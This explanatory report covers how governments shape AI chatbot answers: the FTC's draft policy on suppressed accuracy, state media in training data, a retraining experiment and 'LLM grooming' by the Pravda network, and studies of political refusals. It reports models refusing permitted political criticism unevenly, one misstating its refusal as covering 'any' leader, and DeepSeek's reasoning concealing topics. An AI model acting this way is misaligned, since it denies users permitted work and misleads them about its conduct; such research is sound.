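Two weeks before Trump signed the order, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, used consumer protection law to question the answers of chatbots that his state wasn't buying. He wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, complaining that their chatbots had put Trump last or declined to answer when asked to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. He asked for records of how the companies chose or suppressed information to produce such answers, and suggested that they might be deceiving consumers who expected objective facts.

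A ranking like this isn't a statement of fact, because people who agree on the evidence, such as a president's speeches, appointments and policy on Israel, can still disagree about how much each item should count. The English judges in Simon Singh's case would probably have called it a value judgement. Bailey treated the low rating as a sign that somebody had tampered with the answer. His letter to Microsoft is the hardest to defend because, according to press reports, the company's chatbot, Copilot, was the one that had refused to rank the presidents.

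Attorney General Bailey's letters didn't order the companies to change anything, and no court had ruled on whether the answers were false or deceptive. The companies could decline to cooperate and challenge any formal demand in court. Still, replying to an attorney general costs money, and a company can avoid another letter by making its chatbot refuse to compare presidents. Bailey left the post in September 2025 for a senior job at the FBI.

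### The FTC's theory of deception

In July 2026, a draft from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, set out a similar theory in much more detail. The *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decisions.

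The FTC's draft argues that AI companies have told the public, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems try to give the best answer they can. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital marketing, the draft quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The draft also cites a column reporting that more than 90% of users don't check AI answers further. The FTC concludes that a company deceives its customers if it advertises accuracy while deliberately steering its model towards another aim without disclosing it. Its main example is a company that secretly trains a model to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices" in the facts.

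In *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter explains that a false answer caused by technical limits would raise no problem under Section 5 of the FTC Act, though misleading customers about how often such answers occur might. The FTC would therefore have to show that the company had promised one thing and deliberately built another, whereas a false-news law punishes the falsehood itself. A user who repeated the false answer would face no penalty from the FTC.

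But hidden steering may be hard to prove without deciding what the accurate answer was. If a developer trains a model to compare political violence by deaths instead of incidents, whether an FTC lawyer sees a distortion or a correction will depend on which measure the lawyer thinks is proper. The FTC also can't compare the model with a neutral original, since none exists. PPC Land notes that the draft doesn't define where routine safety training ends and ideological steering begins.

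A company could avoid liability by clearly disclosing that it gives priority to objectives "different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". A line buried in the terms of service would not be enough, nor would a single notice that later advertising obscures. The further a model departs from what people expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure has to be. For example, a campaign group whose chatbot gave only one party's figures on violence would probably need a notice beside the chat. The required wording is less clear for a general-purpose developer. Arnold & Porter asks whether it would be enough to state that a system follows the law, including laws against discrimination.

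### The claim to override state law

That question matters because the FTC aimed the draft partly at state governments. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Moriarty, 2026). The FTC published the draft on 1 July 2026, more than three months late.

The FTC gives the example of a 2024 Colorado law on AI systems that discriminate in decisions about jobs, housing and loans. The FTC says a developer that fears being sued over unequal results may quietly change a model's accurate answers, and that obeying the state law would be no defence against a charge of deceiving customers. It argues that a state law is "impliedly preempted" (overridden, although Congress never said so) where it conflicts with the federal rules.

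Colorado had already replaced the law by then. xAI sued the state in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the case. A federal court stopped Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the original law while the case and the state's rulemaking continued. In May the legislature passed the replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC thinks the new version raises many of the same concerns.

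The claim of a conflict is weaker than it sounds. Courts usually find one when a company can't obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. But the FTC's draft lets a company change its model's answers if it discloses the changes, so a developer could follow Colorado's law and still satisfy the FTC. The FTC would have to argue that adequate disclosure is too difficult in practice. A policy statement also can't override state law by itself. It describes how an agency intends to use its powers, and the law firm BCLP (2026) calls it the least binding form of guidance.

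The five-seat commission voted 2–0 to publish the draft, according to the FTC (2026). Public comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC appears not to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. It could still bring a case on the same theory, because Section 5 is already law. A company could contest the charge before a judge, but many settle. A first violation usually leads to an order to change the practice, with fines only if the company breaks the order. The FTC Act doesn't let consumers sue, so the commissioners would choose almost every case.

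### Supporters and critics of the draft

Supporters of some or all of the draft see it as ordinary consumer protection. Sayyed (2026), in comments on the website of the think tank TechFreedom, wrote that the draft correctly treats a company's motive as irrelevant when steering misleads customers, whether the company acted for political reasons or to obey a state law. He also agreed that a disclaimer hidden in the terms of service is inadequate. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that focuses on foreign threats, called the draft "an important step" in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). It cited a Pew Research Center finding that people who see an AI summary in search results click on its sources only 1% of the time. People who never look at the sources are unlikely to notice a slant.

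FDD wanted the FTC to go further and have companies label answers that rely heavily on the state media of hostile governments. Companies could do this without judging whether the material is true, but somebody would have to decide which governments count as hostile and how much reliance calls for a label.

The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, objected that the First Amendment protects developers' decisions about which sources a model uses and which answers it gives, because these are editorial choices like a newspaper's. It also denied that rules against discrimination force models to produce falsehoods. In its example, an algorithm at LinkedIn recommended more men than women for jobs because men searched for work more aggressively, which wasn't evidence that they were better qualified. Correcting that would make the recommendations more accurate. This is a good answer to the FTC's general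 claim, but some accurate predictions also produce unequal results, and a company that alters those gives up some accuracy for another goal.

The ACLU distinguishes what a model says from what a company does with the output, such as turning down a tenant. The FTC has acted against RealPage, whose tenant-screening tool wrongly linked some applicants to criminal records. An investigator could check the tool's reports against court files, but no comparable record settles how a chatbot should describe slavery or rank presidents.

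In a joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) asked readers to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers. An agency would announce that newspapers promise the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or carry a prominent disclaimer, which few people would call consumer protection. The groups also warned that a future commission could use the same power against what a model says about climate science or vaccine safety. They added that the FTC had cited no survey of what consumers expect, and that its own footnotes showed companies making different promises.

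Unlike these groups, some critics on the right share the FTC's worry about state laws. The *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026), from the free-market R Street Institute, cites a count of more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws, most of them in the states, and argues that developers can't build fifty versions of one chatbot. R Street wants Congress to set national rules and the FTC to act only against state burdens on interstate trade. But it called the FTC's draft "a real Pandora's Box" because federal officials would judge which answers an ideology had distorted. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed that state laws threaten free speech but urged the FTC to use Section 5 with restraint.

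TechFreedom argues that the FTC can no more police bias in AI than in encyclopedias or cable news, and precedent supports this. In 2004 two advocacy groups asked the FTC to act against Fox News for calling itself "Fair and Balanced". The FTC's chairman refused, saying the agency couldn't assess the complaint without judging the news itself, which the First Amendment leaves to the public.

The FTC's best reply is that some hidden steering can be proved without judging whether a model's answers are true. For example, xAI advertised Grok as truth-seeking, but in February 2025 Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An investigator could compare the advertising with the instruction without deciding whether either man had spread misinformation. Cases like this would be easier for the FTC to defend than its own example about historical injustices,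 which requires someone to decide what the undistorted history was.

The three campaign groups proposed a rule for such cases requiring companies to disclose their system prompts. A prompt already exists as text, so disclosing it doesn't force a company to admit to an ideology. In a 2026 study they cite, 89% of participants supported some disclosure of this kind. The rule would have made the Grok instruction public, including to people who didn't know how to extract it. But it would not reveal a slant a developer had put into the training text or the graders' instructions.

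## How state censorship reaches AI models without an order

A government can influence a chatbot that it neither regulates nor buys. If it controls the press in its country's language, it also controls much of what a model can learn in that language, even if a foreign company builds the model. The government doesn't have to contact the developer, and the influence can be unintentional, since an official who censored a newspaper in 2012 was almost certainly not thinking about chatbots.

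### From the censor to the training text

A state that owns its press or dictates its coverage decides what gets printed. State outlets tend to publish a lot and rarely charge readers, so their articles accumulate on the web, while articles that censors stopped never appear there. Developers train language models on text copied from the web, so the models learn from the state's articles but not from the censored ones.

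Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how much AI training text comes from state media. They searched FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages used to train models, for the sites of outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. These outlets supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages, 1.0% of the Russian pages and 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages, depending on the crawl. The shares were much higher in languages with little text online, such as Belarusian (7.8%) and Uyghur (17.8%).

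Some of these outlets are independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Governments controlled the outlets behind 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages, but it was not always the Chinese government. The count relies on a database that reclassified American government broadcasters, including Radio Free Asia, as government-controlled in 2025.

Among English-language state media pages, the share from controlled rather than independent outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Controlled outlets' output more than doubled around 2016, and from late 2024 the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold as publishers blocked the crawlers that collect web text. Publishers have good reasons to keep AI companies from copying their work for free, but each one that blocks crawlers leaves a larger share to outlets that welcome copying.

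### Six studies of state media in models

Even a 0.2% share can matter, because a model's answers about a president depend mostly on the pages that mention the president. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published by Waight, Yang and colleagues in *Nature* in May 2026, traces how material from the press reaches models in six studies, most of them about China.

They first compared the Chinese documents in CulturaX, another public collection of training text, with material scripted or coordinated by the Chinese state. Comparing five words at a time, they found matches in 3.1 million documents (1.64%), about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched. The overall share is well above the 0.2% that Li and colleagues found, probably because matching the words also finds copies on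 other websites, though the two teams searched different collections.

A public collection doesn't prove what OpenAI or Anthropic used, since a company could have filtered out state media. So the team gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models produced the second half 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as with phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. A model is unlikely to complete a distinctive phrase by luck, so this is good evidence that the phrases were in the training text, but it doesn't show that they affected the models' political answers.

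The third study tested that effect directly by continuing the training of Llama-2-13b, a Meta model that anyone can download, on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. If the articles had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. The same researchers give an example in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, and the retrained one answered that China is a democratic country.

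Because the researchers changed the training text themselves, this study shows that adding more state media made the answers more favourable. It doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model because, as the researchers acknowledge, text added at the end of training influences a model more than text mixed in earlier. The retraining also changed answers in other languages, most of all in those with writing systems similar to Chinese.

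In the fourth and fifth studies, the team put the same questions about China's leaders and institutions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers blind and rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 75.3% of cases. The pattern held when other language models judged the answers, including answers to questions that real users had typed. It also appeared in answers about Russia and North Korea.

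This evidence is correlational, because Chinese and English text differ in more ways than censorship. Many Chinese writers sincerely support their government, and some English-language reporting on China may be harsher than the facts justify. The English answer is therefore only a point of comparison, and a more favourable answer isn't necessarily false.

The last study covered 37 countries where one language is dominant. The less free a country's media, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government, compared with their answers in English. In countries with a free press, the answers differed little, and those in the local language were sometimes slightly less favourable. Waight and colleagues call this result correlational too. Countries without a free press may also be poorer or have less text online, and either could affect the answers. But an explanation specific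 to China can't account for a pattern across 37 countries.

The article spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it appeared, companies had retired most of the models in it. The team repeated the work on newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and added DeepSeek and Grok. The results held. With GPT-5.5, tested on 38 countries, answers in the local language again favoured the government more where the press was less free. The newer models also completed the state media phrases much more often than the old ones. This is partly because larger models memorise more text of every kind, so their answers have not necessarily become more slanted to the same degree.

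The researchers have no evidence that any government has set out to influence the models. They expect governments to try in future, if they aren't already.

### Chatbots that search the news

State media can also reach an answer through a chatbot's web search. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined 2,961 citations that AI systems gave in 16 countries when people asked questions in their national language. The systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of news traffic. State outlets received about as many citations as their traffic would predict, while commercial outlets received only 0.61 times the number predicted. The gap therefore comes mostly from commercial outlets being cited less than expected, as one would expect if they are more likely to charge readers or block crawlers.

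State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of citations to a country's own press when the question was in the national language, compared with 6.0% when it was in English.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia, found a larger difference. It collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The assistants rarely identified these sources as state-affiliated. NATO has an interest in this subject and "hostile" is NATO's own category, but the comparison between languages doesn't depend on the label.

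Most of the answers were factually sound, so a citation to Russian state media doesn't mean a voter read something false. A source can also affect an answer through its choice of words. Li and colleagues quote a Russian state outlet saying that Crimea "rejoined Russia" and a Ukrainian one saying that Russia "annexed" it. When they gave four older models state media articles to consult on 251 disputed territories, the models' answers moved towards the claims of the country that published the articles. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments write largely for foreigners.

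### Which leaders a model will criticise

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compared countries using only English, whereas the studies above compare languages. The Board is a group of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions about posts and is funded by money Meta placed in a trust. In March 2026 it tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, sending its requests from Australia. The questions concerned five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

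The Board gave the models seven requests, each about four targets in every place, such as the president or the government as a whole, and repeated them five times to get 13,524 responses. Two of the seven asked for criticism, in a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. The models refused 34% of these when the target was in a restrictive country and 14% when it was in a permissive one, based on at most 4,000 responses. They refused to give a yes-or-no opinion on a leader 41% of the time for both groups of countries, and they refused nearly all requests to joke about or justify violence.

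The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

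Google's two models behaved in opposite ways, and Meta's model refused about as often as the Chinese ones did. So neither the developer's country nor a general property of web text alone can explain the pattern. A developer can evidently build a model without the gap.

The Oversight Board warned that it could not determine the cause, which could be training text, fine-tuning, deliberate restrictions or a combination of these. Its results suggest that caution about safety may play a part. When models answered that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their written rationales mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments. Someone can go to prison for a flyer against the Thai king, so a model trained to avoid endangering people may refuse more often to write one. Thai law would then restrict a user in Brisbane through a sensible safety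 rule.

Caution about safety doesn't easily explain the results for Taiwan. Taiwan protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, and the difference was largest in Anthropic's models. The models may have avoided Taiwan because it is a sensitive subject for China.

The Board tested the underlying models in English, with a generic instruction and the cloud providers' extra filters switched off, so people who use a chatbot app may get different results.

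### Models built in China

Chinese developers work with censored text and also under direct rules, including tests a chatbot must pass before release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Pan and Xu tried to separate the two influences. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, in versions from 2023 and 2025. The questions came from events that China had censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. For most models, the researchers asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

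The Chinese model BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers missed every key point, compared with 6% to 10% of the American models'.

Pan and Xu give two reasons why training text can only be part of the explanation. First, if censored Chinese text were the main cause, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. All the models did refuse more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. Second, Chinese models refused much less often when asked 30 less sensitive questions on topics that people in China can openly discuss. A technical weakness or a different market should have affected their answers on every topic.

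The first argument is weaker than it looks. In the retraining experiment by Waight and colleagues, Chinese state media also changed a model's answers in other languages, so a small difference between languages doesn't rule out a large effect of the training text. The second argument is stronger, and the form of the answers supports it. Training on newspaper articles can lead a model to praise the Communist Party but is unlikely to make it apologise and decline to answer, so refusals more probably come from fine-tuning or filters that the company added.

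ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one whose version came out before China's rules took effect in August 2023. That timing might explain the difference, but so might its academic origins. The researchers caution that their study can't prove regulation caused the refusals, but they think the most likely explanation is that companies restrict answers to comply with the government.

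Whatever its cause, censorship in AI models also affects people outside China. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used software that distinguishes censored from uncensored Chinese text with 91% accuracy, and found signs of censorship in every model it tested. Outside China, the people most exposed are emigrants who still ask their questions in Chinese.

### Flooding the web on purpose

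Some propagandists seem to be writing for AI models. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model trained on text filtered to remove Russian propaganda, reports that a group of sites called the Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network apparently aimed more to get its articles into AI training data than to attract human readers, a tactic researchers call LLM grooming.

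In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published its full list of questions, had used obscure questions, and had included in its count some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported the disinformation. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), just four of which used the site to support a false claim.

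Almost all of the 34 came in reply to narrow questions about details that the mainstream press had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects with so little reliable text that a search returns whatever exists. On this account, the problem arises only when a user asks a very specific question about a neglected subject and the chatbot's safeguards also fail. The study was small and took place on a single day, but it gives a better idea than NewsGuard's figure of how chatbots handle a wider range of questions.

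Later tests produced higher numbers. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covered topics where the Index had found a data void, and reported that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven in ten answers. The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% refuted them.

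These results are compatible with a small overall effect, because the testers deliberately looked for weak spots. Someone who writes the only article on an invented scandal can get it into a chatbot's answer if somebody asks about it. The Latvian study is the best guide to what ordinary voters would see. In it, the Pravda network supplied only 1% of the citations to hostile sources. Openly state-run Russian media and institutions supplied most of them, and they appeared most often on well-documented subjects, a pattern that data voids can't explain. Exposure also didn't rise before the election, as it might have during a campaign to influence the vote. A government with a large official press appears to gain more from its ordinary output than from secret websites.

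Seeding and data voids are also not fully distinct, since a state can create a void by suppressing other accounts. Russia's false-news law does this to reporting on the war. The TildeOpen developers argue that Russian-language pages on such subjects tend to reflect one approved view because the law has removed the others.

Their remedy was to exclude sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and to filter Russian text on certain topics. This is reasonable, but it means that a list drawn up by governments helps determine what the model may learn from. Developers have to filter the text by their own criteria or accept the censor's selection.

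### Refusing, leaving out and stating a falsehood

Censorship can show up in an answer as a refusal, an omission or a false statement, and users don't notice all of these equally.

A refusal is easy to see, but the reason given for it may be wrong. In the Oversight Board's test, Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and in one reply it extended the refusal to "any other political leader". Yet it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who asked only about Xi could have wrongly concluded that the model treated all leaders alike. Sometimes a refusal gives no hint that politics is involved. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because inscriptions praising Mao Zedong stand nearby.

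Omissions are hard to notice. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model wrote about managing the internet lawfully and keeping it clean, but never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Only a reader who already knew about the Firewall would have noticed the omission. Models that show their reasoning can reveal what they leave out. According to *Do language models favor their home countries?*, DeepSeek's reasoning about how to rate Xi often mentioned avoiding sensitive topics such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, which its final answers never raised. When the reasoning isn't visible, a user has to ask another model, or ask in another language, and compare the answers.

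One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Anyone who checks a statement like this can easily see that it is false, but the people who most need the answer are the least likely to know that it is wrong, and in China the pages that would correct it may be blocked. Even a user who catches the mistake can't tell whether a company suppressed the truth or the model made something up, as the American models sometimes did on the same questions.

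## Legal limits on governments that label falsehoods

Censorship that reaches a model through its training text leaves no decision to appeal. But a court reviewing a false-news law or a removal order can ask who decided that the statement was false, what harm it threatened and whether a judge looked at it first. Courts in several countries have tested legal limits on each of these points. Most of these limits restrict how governments judge a statement, and do much less to restrict which statements they choose to pursue.

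### The international test

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, allows a government to restrict speech only if the restriction passes three tests. A law must define the restriction clearly enough for people to know what it forbids. The restriction must protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals. It must also be necessary, so a government can't ban a statement if a milder measure would work as well.

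Stopping falsehood is not among the aims for which international standards let governments restrict speech, so a government has to show that a false statement endangers one of the permitted aims. Public confidence in the government, which Singapore's online falsehoods law (POFMA) protects, is not one of them. In March 2017 the free-expression monitors of the United Nations and of regional bodies for Europe, the Americas and Africa applied these standards in a Joint Declaration on "fake news". They concluded that general bans based on vague ideas such as "false news" are incompatible with international standards and that states should abolish them. They added that the right to pass on information is not limited to correct statements.

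The declaration is not legally binding, and the treaty binds only its members, which do not include Singapore or Malaysia. Russia is a member but still imprisoned Ilya Yashin. The test has the most effect in countries whose courts apply a similar one.

The test also applies to one restriction at a time, so, like an appeal under POFMA, it does little against selective enforcement. The treaty separately forbids discrimination over political opinion, but a speaker making that claim would need evidence that the government had left similar falsehoods alone, and few speakers could collect it.

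### India's fact-check unit

In April 2023 India's government changed its internet rules to require platforms to make reasonable efforts not to carry information about the "business of the Central Government" that a government fact-check unit had identified as "fake, false or misleading". A platform that ignored the unit risked losing its safe harbour, which is its immunity from liability for what users post. The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and an association of magazines challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*.

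In January 2024 the two judges who heard the case disagreed on every point. Patel (2024), in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India*, objected that the government would be the only judge of what was false about itself, and that nobody knew what standard or material the unit would use. He accepted that some things are simply true, such as that the Thames runs through London, but said the rule was aimed at less certain claims, such as doubts about official poverty figures or about what happened in a border skirmish. He also pointed out that India's law of evidence allows a court to find a fact proved, disproved or "not proved", whereas the unit could flag a claim as false without a middle category.

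Patel thought platforms would give in every time. A company would take down one user's post to protect its whole business, and "no intermediary is quixotic enough to take up cudgels for free speech". The threat would fall on the company, although the user had the strongest reason to fight.

Justice Neela Gokhale voted to uphold the rule. She considered the challenge premature because it rested on fears of misuse by a unit that had not started work. According to *Judgment Matrix of Kunal Kamra* (Gupta, 2024), she also thought that words like "false" and "misleading" have clear ordinary meanings, that officials are not biased merely because the government appoints them, and that a platform could add a disclaimer instead of deleting a post. She added that anyone whose post the unit wrongly flagged could go to court. That remedy is weaker than it sounds, because the user would be suing over a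 removal that, formally, the platform chose.

A third judge, A. S. Chandurkar, broke the tie in September 2024 by agreeing with Patel. In the Bombay High Court's *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024), he concluded that the rule violated the constitutional rights to equality, free speech and the practice of a profession, and that its key terms were vague and too broad. He also held that the government could not save the rule by promising to apply it narrowly. According to BOOM's *Bombay High Court Rules Centre's FCU Unconstitutional* (2024), he rejected the idea that the state must ensure citizens receive only correct information.

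By abolishing the unit's power over platforms, the ruling stopped the government from both choosing cases and judging them. Requiring the unit to be independent would not have done this by itself. An independent unit with the same remit might have reached fairer verdicts, but it would still have examined only claims about the government and none about the opposition. A related criticism in Verfassungsblog (2024) was that the court was right but should have looked beyond whether the government may decide what is false.

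### What India's government did next

On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend the Bombay ruling, sent the government's appeal to a bench of three judges and said it would lay down principles for curbing misinformation online. According to The Wire, the government answered "when we see it, we know it is fake" when the challengers asked who decides what is fake.

The government has meanwhile relied on another route that does not require it to call anything false. Under MeitY's *Information Technology Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code Amendment Rules 2025* (2025), a platform must remove unlawful material after a court order or a reasoned written notice from a senior official. The government presented the seniority requirement and a periodic review of the notices as safeguards (Press Information Bureau, 2025). These are better than an unexplained demand from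 a junior officer, but everyone who applies them works for the government. In February 2026, the removal deadline fell from 36 hours to three (SCC Online, 2026).

Officials send many of these notices through a portal called Sahyog. In the year to October 2025 they issued more than 2,300 blocking orders to 19 platforms, according to The Wire (2026). ICONnect's *The Republic of Cockroaches* describes how the person who wrote the material often learns of an order only from a message that an account has been "withheld in India in response to a legal demand", with no reasons and no way to appeal.

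A judge in Karnataka upheld the portal in September 2025. X, which had brought that case, appealed, and Kamra filed a new challenge in Bombay. In July 2026 the Supreme Court of India (2026) paused these and two related cases, but not the portal itself, while it considered hearing the cases together. In September the Bombay court adjourned Kamra's case without setting a date. In November an official of the opposition Congress party's youth wing, who alleges that Meta has restricted posts related to the party leader Rahul Gandhi, filed another case. webindia123's *Youth Congress leader moves Delhi HC against IT rules provision* (2026) reports that the case concerns a duty on platforms to use automated tools to find and block material that earlier orders restricted.

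### A judge who adopts the government's verdict

A June 2026 order from the Delhi High Court shows how little review by an independent judge may add. Posts had claimed that the law minister and 75 judges had flown to London for a badminton tournament, but the accompanying photographs came from an event in Delhi. The Press Information Bureau's fact-check unit, which the struck-down rule would have empowered, said that two ministers had not made the trip. India's badminton association then petitioned the court to have the coverage removed. The government was the opposing party, but it supported the association's account of the facts.

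In the Delhi High Court case *Badminton Association of India v Union of India* (2026), Justice Tejas Karia called the material false on its face ("ex-facie false"), relying on the bureau's fact-check and the government lawyer's confirmation of it. He ordered platforms and search engines to remove the listed items, and anything substantially similar, within 24 hours of an official notification. None of the publishers was a party to the case.

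An accurate correction of one rumour was used to justify removing articles, some of which had reported the government's denials. The Wire (2026) found that the *National Herald* article said 75 judges had not travelled, and that *ThePrint* described the allegations against the minister as refuted. The articles also reported that two judges from Allahabad had taken part, and the government told the court that two Allahabad judges had visited London in a private capacity. They asked who had sponsored the event and whether judges should attend such events.

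Independence from ministers was not enough in this case, because the stories were about judges. The order named the Chief Justice, Surya Kant, among the people it protected, and he had also presided when the Supreme Court took up the fact-check appeal. Letting the publishers reply would have shown how the articles differed from the rumour, whatever the judge's sympathies.

### Harm as well as falsity

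Some courts have gone further and held that even a fair finding of falsity does not justify punishment. In the 1980s Ernst Zündel, a German living in Toronto, published a booklet that denied the Holocaust. A jury convicted him under a section of Canada's criminal code that set a prison term of up to two years for anyone who wilfully published news that he knew to be false and that was likely to injure a "public interest".

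In *R v Zundel* (1992) the Supreme Court of Canada struck down, by four votes to three, the offence of knowingly publishing false news likely to harm a public interest. Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote for the majority that the constitution protects even deliberate lies unless the state can justify restricting them. The offence descended from a law of 1275 that protected great nobles from damaging rumours, and she found no sign that Parliament had later aimed it at racism. She thought "public interest" could mean almost anything. For example, a doctor who exaggerated the spread of an epidemic to persuade people to be vaccinated might commit the crime. She also doubted that requiring proof that speakers knew their claims were false would protect unpopular speakers, since jurors who find a claim obviously false tend to assume that the speaker knew it. Russian courts have routinely made that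 assumption by treating the defence ministry's statements as common knowledge.

The three dissenters replied that the prosecution had to prove falsity, knowledge and likely harm beyond reasonable doubt, which is more than most false-news laws require. They thought that deliberate lies had little value and that lies vilifying a minority did serious harm. They would have interpreted "public interest" in light of the constitution's commitments to equality and multiculturalism. Their argument is strong in Zündel's own case, but Canada did not need this offence to deal with racist propaganda because it had a separate law against promoting hatred, which the same court had upheld two years earlier.

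Unlike the Canadian offence, Zimbabwe's did not require the speaker to know that the report was false. It punished false reports "likely to cause fear, alarm or despondency" with up to seven years in prison. In January 1999 *The Standard*, a Harare newspaper, reported that the army had arrested officers over a coup plot. Soldiers detained and tortured the editor, Mark Chavunduka, and the reporter, Ray Choto, and prosecutors charged them over the story.

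In *Chavunduka v Minister of Home Affairs* (2000), the Supreme Court of Zimbabwe unanimously struck out the offence of publishing false news likely to cause alarm. Chief Justice Anthony Gubbay reasoned that "false" covered any inaccuracy, however small, and that much ordinary news alarms somebody. Because the prosecution only had to show that alarm was likely, a court could convict a journalist even if no reader had been frightened. Malaysia's 2021 emergency ordinance used nearly the same wording.

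Zimbabwe's parliament later wrote similar offences into other laws, one of which set a maximum sentence of twenty years in prison. The Constitutional Court struck out part of that law in 2014, but police used the struck-out part in January 2021 to arrest Hopewell Chin'ono, a journalist who had tweeted about a police officer allegedly beating a baby to death. He spent almost three weeks in jail, and in April a judge threw out the charge because the offence no longer existed.

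The American case involved a lie about a checkable fact. In 2007, Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board, told a public meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor, though he had never served in the armed forces. The Stolen Valor Act made such a claim a crime whether or not anyone believed it or lost anything because of it.

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. The six gave different reasons. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four, said that falsehood alone does not remove constitutional protection. He noted that people had already exposed and ridiculed Alvarez, and suggested that the government could publish a database of medal winners. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, gave false statements less protection but thought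 a narrower law could achieve the government's aim. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, argued that such lies have no value in themselves and that Alvarez's lie diminished a real honour. But he accepted that it would be dangerous to let the state punish false statements about history, science or other matters of public concern. All nine justices therefore saw a danger in the kind of power that false-news laws give to ministers.

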